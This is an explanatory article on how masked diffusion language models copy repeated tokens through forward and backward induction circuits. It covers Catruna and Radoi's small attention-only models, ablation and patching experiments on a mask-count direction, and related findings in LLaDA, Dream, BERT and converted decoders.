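In protein models, Pomerants and colleagues found induction heads that link the two copies of a repeat, but they averaged over the two directions of copying. In July 2026, Catruna and Radoi measured the directions separately in language models small enough to analyze in detail. They trained masked diffusion models with one, two and three layers, and causal decoders of matching design. The models have no feed-forward networks, so attention heads do all the computation between the embeddings and the output. Catruna and Radoi also analyzed versions without layer normalization, in which the residual stream is the sum of the token embedding, the position embedding and the heads' outputs.

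### Measuring a copy

Like the test that Olsson and colleagues used for causal models, this one has a sequence of random tokens that appears twice, but with one token hidden in one of the copies. A model gives every token some probability anyway, so the test needs a control in which the repeat does not supply the answer. The induction score is the gain over that control:

$$\text{score} = \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{repeat}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{control})$$

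The two-layer diffusion model scored 4.13 nats (natural-log units) when the answer was in the earlier copy, so the repeat made the right token about 62 times as probable ($e^{4.13} \approx 62$). The model scored 4.07 nats when the answer was in the later copy, a ratio of about 59.

A causal decoder could not use the later copy, so the score of 4.07 depends on backward flow. The two results are nearly equal.

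The score measures how many times more probable the right token is than in the control, not how often the model predicts it. If the right token has a probability of 0.01 percent in the control, a score of 62 raises it to only 0.62 percent, and the model would probably still choose another token. If the control probability is 1 percent, the same score raises it to 62 percent.

### Finding the source by its neighbors

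Suppose the input is "W X A Y R ... W X [MASK] Y R", where each letter stands for a random token. The model should fill the gap with A.

In layer 0, the first layer in Catruna and Radoi's numbering, some heads attend to the previous token and others to the next one. At both the mask and A, these heads write X and Y into the residual stream as the left and right neighbors. The two positions started with different embeddings, but they now contain the same information about their neighbors. In layer 1, induction heads at the mask attend to A because it has a matching neighbor, and they raise A's score in the prediction.

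Swapping the copies, so that the input is "W X [MASK] Y R ... W X A Y R", changes only the direction of the last transfer. Layer 0 does the same work as before because the neighbors have not changed. The match in layer 1 is also the same, since "X on the left" and "Y on the right" describe A equally well wherever it is.

| Transfer | A in the earlier copy | A in the later copy |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0: the mask reads X | Forward | Forward |
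| Layer 0: A reads X | Forward | Forward |
| Layer 0: the mask reads Y | Backward | Backward |
| Layer 0: A reads Y | Backward | Backward |
| Layer 1: the mask reads A | Forward | Backward |

Part of the circuit therefore runs backward even when the model copies from earlier text. As with ALBERT's pronouns, someone who looked only at the last step would miss this.

### Building the query at a mask

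Forming the query is easier for a causal induction head. In "a b c a b", the example in *What Survives the Reset* (2026), the head can form its query directly from the embedding of the second "b", and only the key depends on an earlier head's output.

This does not work at a mask, because every masked position has the same token embedding. A query formed from only that embedding and the position would be the same whether the neighbors were X and Y or any other pair. Information about the neighbors has to reach the mask before an induction head there can attend to other occurrences of them, so in a masked model both the query and the key depend on earlier heads.

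A one-layer masked model therefore cannot run this circuit. It could raise the score of every token that appears in the text, but it could not single out A.

The two designs also use the query and key matrices differently. The causal head compares a token's own identity with another position's record of the token to that position's left, while the masked head compares two records of the same kind. This similarity between the things compared could be one reason masked training tends to produce symmetric query-key weights.

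### Evidence from ablation and from the weights

Catruna and Radoi located the heads by ablation. This shows that copying depends on them, but a layer-0 head could matter for some reason other than helping with the query. To check what each head contributes, they split the attention score between the mask, at position $m$, and the source, at position $s$:

$$\text{score}_{ms} = \sum_a \sum_b (x_m^a)^\top W\, x_s^b$$

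Here $W$ is the product of the query and key matrices, and $a$ and $b$ run over the parts of the residual stream. A model with a token embedding, a position embedding and two layer-0 heads would have four parts at each position and 16 terms in the sum.

If the account is right, the largest term for an induction head that matches left neighbors should be the one in which the previous-token head supplies both the query and the key. For a head that matches right neighbors, it should be the one in which the next-token head supplies both. The expected term was the largest in all the induction heads selected from six diffusion models with two or three layers. It contributed between 2.7 and 8.3 to the score, and every other term contributed less than 2.4. Because the softmax exponentiates scores, a contribution of 2.7 multiplies the source's attention weight by about 15 relative to a position without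 it, and a contribution of 8.3 multiplies it by about 4,000.

The value and output matrices determine what the head does after the match. Catruna and Radoi took a random sample of 26 tokens and calculated how attending to each one through a representative induction head would change the scores at the mask. Attending to a token usually raised that token's own score, as copying requires, but the token ranked first across the full vocabulary in only about one in five cases. The head would therefore often need contributions from other heads for the copied token to rank first.

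In an intact repeat, both neighbors point to A, so the effects of matching each one cannot be separated. Catruna and Radoi therefore also tested inputs with conflicting neighbors, such as "X A P ... Q B Y ... X [MASK] Y", where the left neighbor points to A and the right neighbor points to B. A head that matches left neighbors should favor A, one that matches right neighbors should favor B, and one that needs the whole phrase would have no clear target. This tests whether the model can use each neighbor on its own. The weights suggest that it can, but they cannot establish this because they do not show how the rest of the network resolves the conflict.

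### What the right-hand context adds

Catruna and Radoi tested whether masked training produces a better copying mechanism or just gives the model more text to work with. They limited the diffusion model to the text to the left of the mask, which is all a decoder can see. It scored 2.23, while the matched decoder scored 3.46. With the same information, the decoder raised the probability of the right token about 3.4 times as much.

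With both sides visible, the diffusion model scored 4.39 and overtook the decoder by 0.93 nats, a factor of about 2.5. Catruna and Radoi conclude that its advantage comes from access to both sides.

The circuit explains some of the drop to 2.23. Without Y, the heads that match right neighbors have nothing to match, so the model has only half of its usual mechanism. Training may also explain some of the drop. A decoder is trained to predict from left context at every position, while random masking rarely leaves a long stretch of text visible and everything after it hidden. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about the diffusion model LLaDA. The comparison is therefore good evidence that these trained models don't have a stronger one-sided mechanism, but a diffusion model trained more on one-sided prediction might do better.

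The tokens nearest the mask matter most to the two-layer model's score. When Catruna and Radoi kept the two tokens on each side of the mask visible and hid more and more of the rest, the score rose slightly, from 4.31 to 4.71, as masking reached 90 percent. Perhaps fewer tokens were left to compete for the induction heads' attention. When they hid the nearby tokens instead, the score fell to about 0.5, which corresponds to a ratio of only 1.6. The circuit as described would fail in this way, because layer 0 would have no neighbors to record at the mask.

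### Why a diffusion model might count its masks

Image diffusion models usually receive a timestep, a number indicating how much noise the input contains. Catruna and Radoi's models did not receive one, and in theory they did not need it. Ou, Nie and colleagues proved in *Your Absorbing Discrete Diffusion Secretly Models the Conditional Distributions of Clean Data* (2024) that the ideal prediction at a mask depends only on the visible tokens. Time enters their formula only as a multiplier that is the same for every candidate token.

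The input also gives the time away. Under a common masking schedule, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models*, calculated that a text of $L$ tokens with $n$ masks most likely comes from time

$$t = \frac{n-1}{L-1}$$

on a scale from 0 to 1. With 512 masks among 1,024 tokens, this is almost exactly 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.016. A network that can estimate the share of masked tokens therefore knows the timestep without being told.

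Catruna and Radoi found that their models estimate what share of the whole sequence is masked. They trained a linear probe to predict this share from the residual stream at a single position. The probe explained none of the variation at the input embeddings, as expected, since one token carries no information about the rest. After the attention heads of layer 0, it explained 82 to 91 percent in all six models, at both masked and visible positions.

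A single head could do most of this counting by spreading its attention evenly. If 30 percent of the tokens are masks and the value vector for a mask has a distinctive direction, the head's output contains that direction scaled by 0.3. To count every mask from a position near the beginning, the head would have to read mostly from later tokens. But because masking is random, the share of masks in one part of a text is usually close to the share in the rest. A head that read only earlier tokens could therefore also give the probe much of the information required, except near the start. The probe's success alone does not show that the count uses backward flow.

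### Whether the models use the count

As a first check on whether the number of masks affects predictions, Catruna and Radoi kept the visible tokens around a mask fixed and added masks only at distant positions. The predictions became less certain, with entropy rising by 0.29 to 0.45 nats across the six models. Catruna and Radoi take this as a sign that the models use the overall share of masks.

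Another possible reason for the rise is that each added mask hides a token that may have helped with the prediction. Even Ou and colleagues' ideal model, which needs no timestep, would usually become less certain with less visible text.

The patching experiment deals with this objection. Catruna and Radoi ran the model on a lightly masked input, but replaced one part of the residual stream at the predicted position, the direction that encodes the share of masks, with its value from a heavily masked run. All the originally visible tokens stayed visible. The measure was the fraction of the entropy difference that the patch reproduced:

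$$\text{recovery} = \frac{H_{\text{patched}} - H_{\text{low}}}{H_{\text{high}} - H_{\text{low}}}$$

Here $H_{\text{low}}$ and $H_{\text{high}}$ are the entropies in the lightly and heavily masked runs. The patch raised the entropy in all six models, while a patch of equal size in a random direction had little effect. So the models use the count, and it makes their predictions less certain when more of the text is missing.

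It is much less clear how much they use it. Recovery averaged about 40 percent but ranged from 13 to 88 percent. If the full difference were 0.40 nats, the patch would add 0.05 nats in the model with the lowest recovery and 0.35 in the model with the highest. Catruna and Radoi expected only partial recovery, because they changed a single position after layer 0 and later heads can recompute the true share from the other positions. In the model with 13 percent recovery, the loss of useful tokens could also explain most of the rise. Patching the same direction at every position would help separate these explanations, because later heads could no longer recover the original count from other positions.

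### Extra masks in larger models

Piskorz and colleagues found that the number of masks also affects the predictions of much larger models. They prompted LLaDA and Dream with 50 worked examples, followed by a question whose answer was one masked token. In one task, the model had to choose the adjective from "knit", "quirky" and "persuade". Ten of the examples illustrated the right rule, and the other 40 were distractors. The researchers then added more masks at the end of the prompt but scored only the first one.

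This design hides no words, so a change in accuracy cannot come from missing information. The extra masks come after the one the model has to fill, so any effect they have on it must travel backward.

| Model | Largest drop with extra masks (points) | Largest drop with extra dots (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, base | 23 | 3 |
| LLaDA, instruction-tuned | 27 | 10 |

The dots controlled for the effect of adding a long run of identical tokens. Dream lost only 6 to 8 points with about 20 extra masks, and dots affected it about as much as masks did. Piskorz and colleagues suggest that masks may be less central to Dream because it began as a decoder.

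In LLaDA, at least, masks have an effect of their own. The effect could come from an internal count like the one in the small models, or from the extra masks drawing attention away from the examples. Piskorz and colleagues favor the second explanation. Their gradient measurements fit it, since the answer was far more sensitive to an average extra mask than to an average visible token. But the same was true in Dream, which lost much less accuracy.

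LLaDA recovered much of its accuracy when it was fine-tuned to make the same prediction regardless of the number of extra masks, so training can reduce its dependence on them. Filling in the extra masks over 40 steps also helped. To test whether a count of the masks causes this dependence, an experimenter could look for a mask-share direction in LLaDA and patch it, as Catruna and Radoi did.

When Piskorz and colleagues moved the masked question around in the same prompts, both models did best with the relevant examples close to it, on either side. Accuracy was lowest when the question came before all the examples. Dream generally did better with the relevant examples on the left, a bias it may have inherited from Qwen2.5. These tasks require a model to infer a rule, which is harder than copying a token, but the results are a reason not to expect the near-equal scores of 4.13 and 4.07 in every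 large model.

### Looking for the circuit in BERT

Cynthia Chen's *Exploring Induction Heads*, an undated student project at Harvard, applied the repeated-token test to BERT. It used 200 random tokens followed by the same 200, with one token masked in the second copy. Several heads, all in the last three of BERT's 12 layers, attended strongly from the mask to the matching token in the first copy. With three copies and the mask in the middle one, the same heads divided their attention between the earlier and later matches. A head that finds matches by their neighbors should do this, because both matches fit equally well.

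The project also shuffled the second copy, so that the mask's left and right neighbors pointed to different places in the first copy, as in a conflicting-neighbor test. The same heads attended faintly to both places. BERT's copying heads may therefore combine evidence from both sides, whereas Catruna and Radoi's models have separate heads for left and right neighbors.

BERT also has the other parts the circuit needs, since the previous-token and next-token heads that Clark and colleagues found come early enough to prepare both the query and the key. But the project measured only attention. It did not remove any heads or check whether the copying heads use what the neighbor heads write. Ablation is a proposed next step.

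### Copying in large diffusion models

In *BYOD*, Kuiper and Bagheri (2026) tested backward copying in LLaDA and in decoders they had converted to masked diffusion. Their conversion trained only small additions to the query and value matrices, which took three to four hours on one GPU. The test prompt instructed the model to complete "Answer: [MASK]. COPY: apple." by copying the last word.

| Model | Copied the word exactly (%) |
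|---|---|
| LLaDA | 100 |
| Converted Gemma 2 9B | 100 |
| Converted Ministral 8B | 100 |
| Converted Llama 3.1 8B | 90 |
| Converted Llama 3.1 8B, trained twice as long | 70 |
| Converted Qwen2.5 7B | 20 |

Without the later word, none of the models produced the right answer. Adding it changed the top prediction on every item in every model, including Qwen2.5, so information from the later word always reached the mask. However, some of the converted models often failed to copy the word.

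The example suits the two-way circuit because a colon comes before both the mask and "apple" and a period comes after both, so heads that match neighbors could find the source. A model could also follow the instruction to look for the word after "COPY:". Changing the punctuation around one of the two positions would make the neighbors differ while leaving the instruction intact. If copying then became less reliable, that would suggest the model uses the circuit, and ablating the heads that match neighbors could confirm it.

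Other related work on large diffusion models does not test this mechanism. Dai and colleagues looked for retrieval heads, which attend to the relevant words in the prompt while the model writes its answer, and found them mainly in the middle and later layers of diffusion models. Copying heads would have to be there if earlier heads prepare their queries, but the retrieval score does not measure how a head finds its target. Kong and colleagues compared decoders with their converted versions on four tasks, none of which involves repeated random tokens.

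Findings about induction heads in causal models were also hard to extend from small models to large ones. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 decoders and removed heads more than 50,000 times. They considered their evidence that induction heads drive most learning from context to be strong and causal in small attention-only models, but only correlational in large ones. Feed-forward networks are one obstacle, because they can change the information about neighboring tokens between the heads that write it and the heads that use it. Catruna and Radoi's models have no feed-forward networks. Their random tokens also have no meaning, so the circuit might play a smaller part in ordinary text, where a model has many other clues to a missing word.

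The mechanism may also depend on the model having masks. A diffusion model such as DiffusionGemma, which starts from random tokens, has a visible but usually wrong token at each position it must correct. A head there could form a query from that token, but it would first need to detect that the token was wrong. The model also has no masks to count, so it would have to estimate its progress from how well the tokens fit together.
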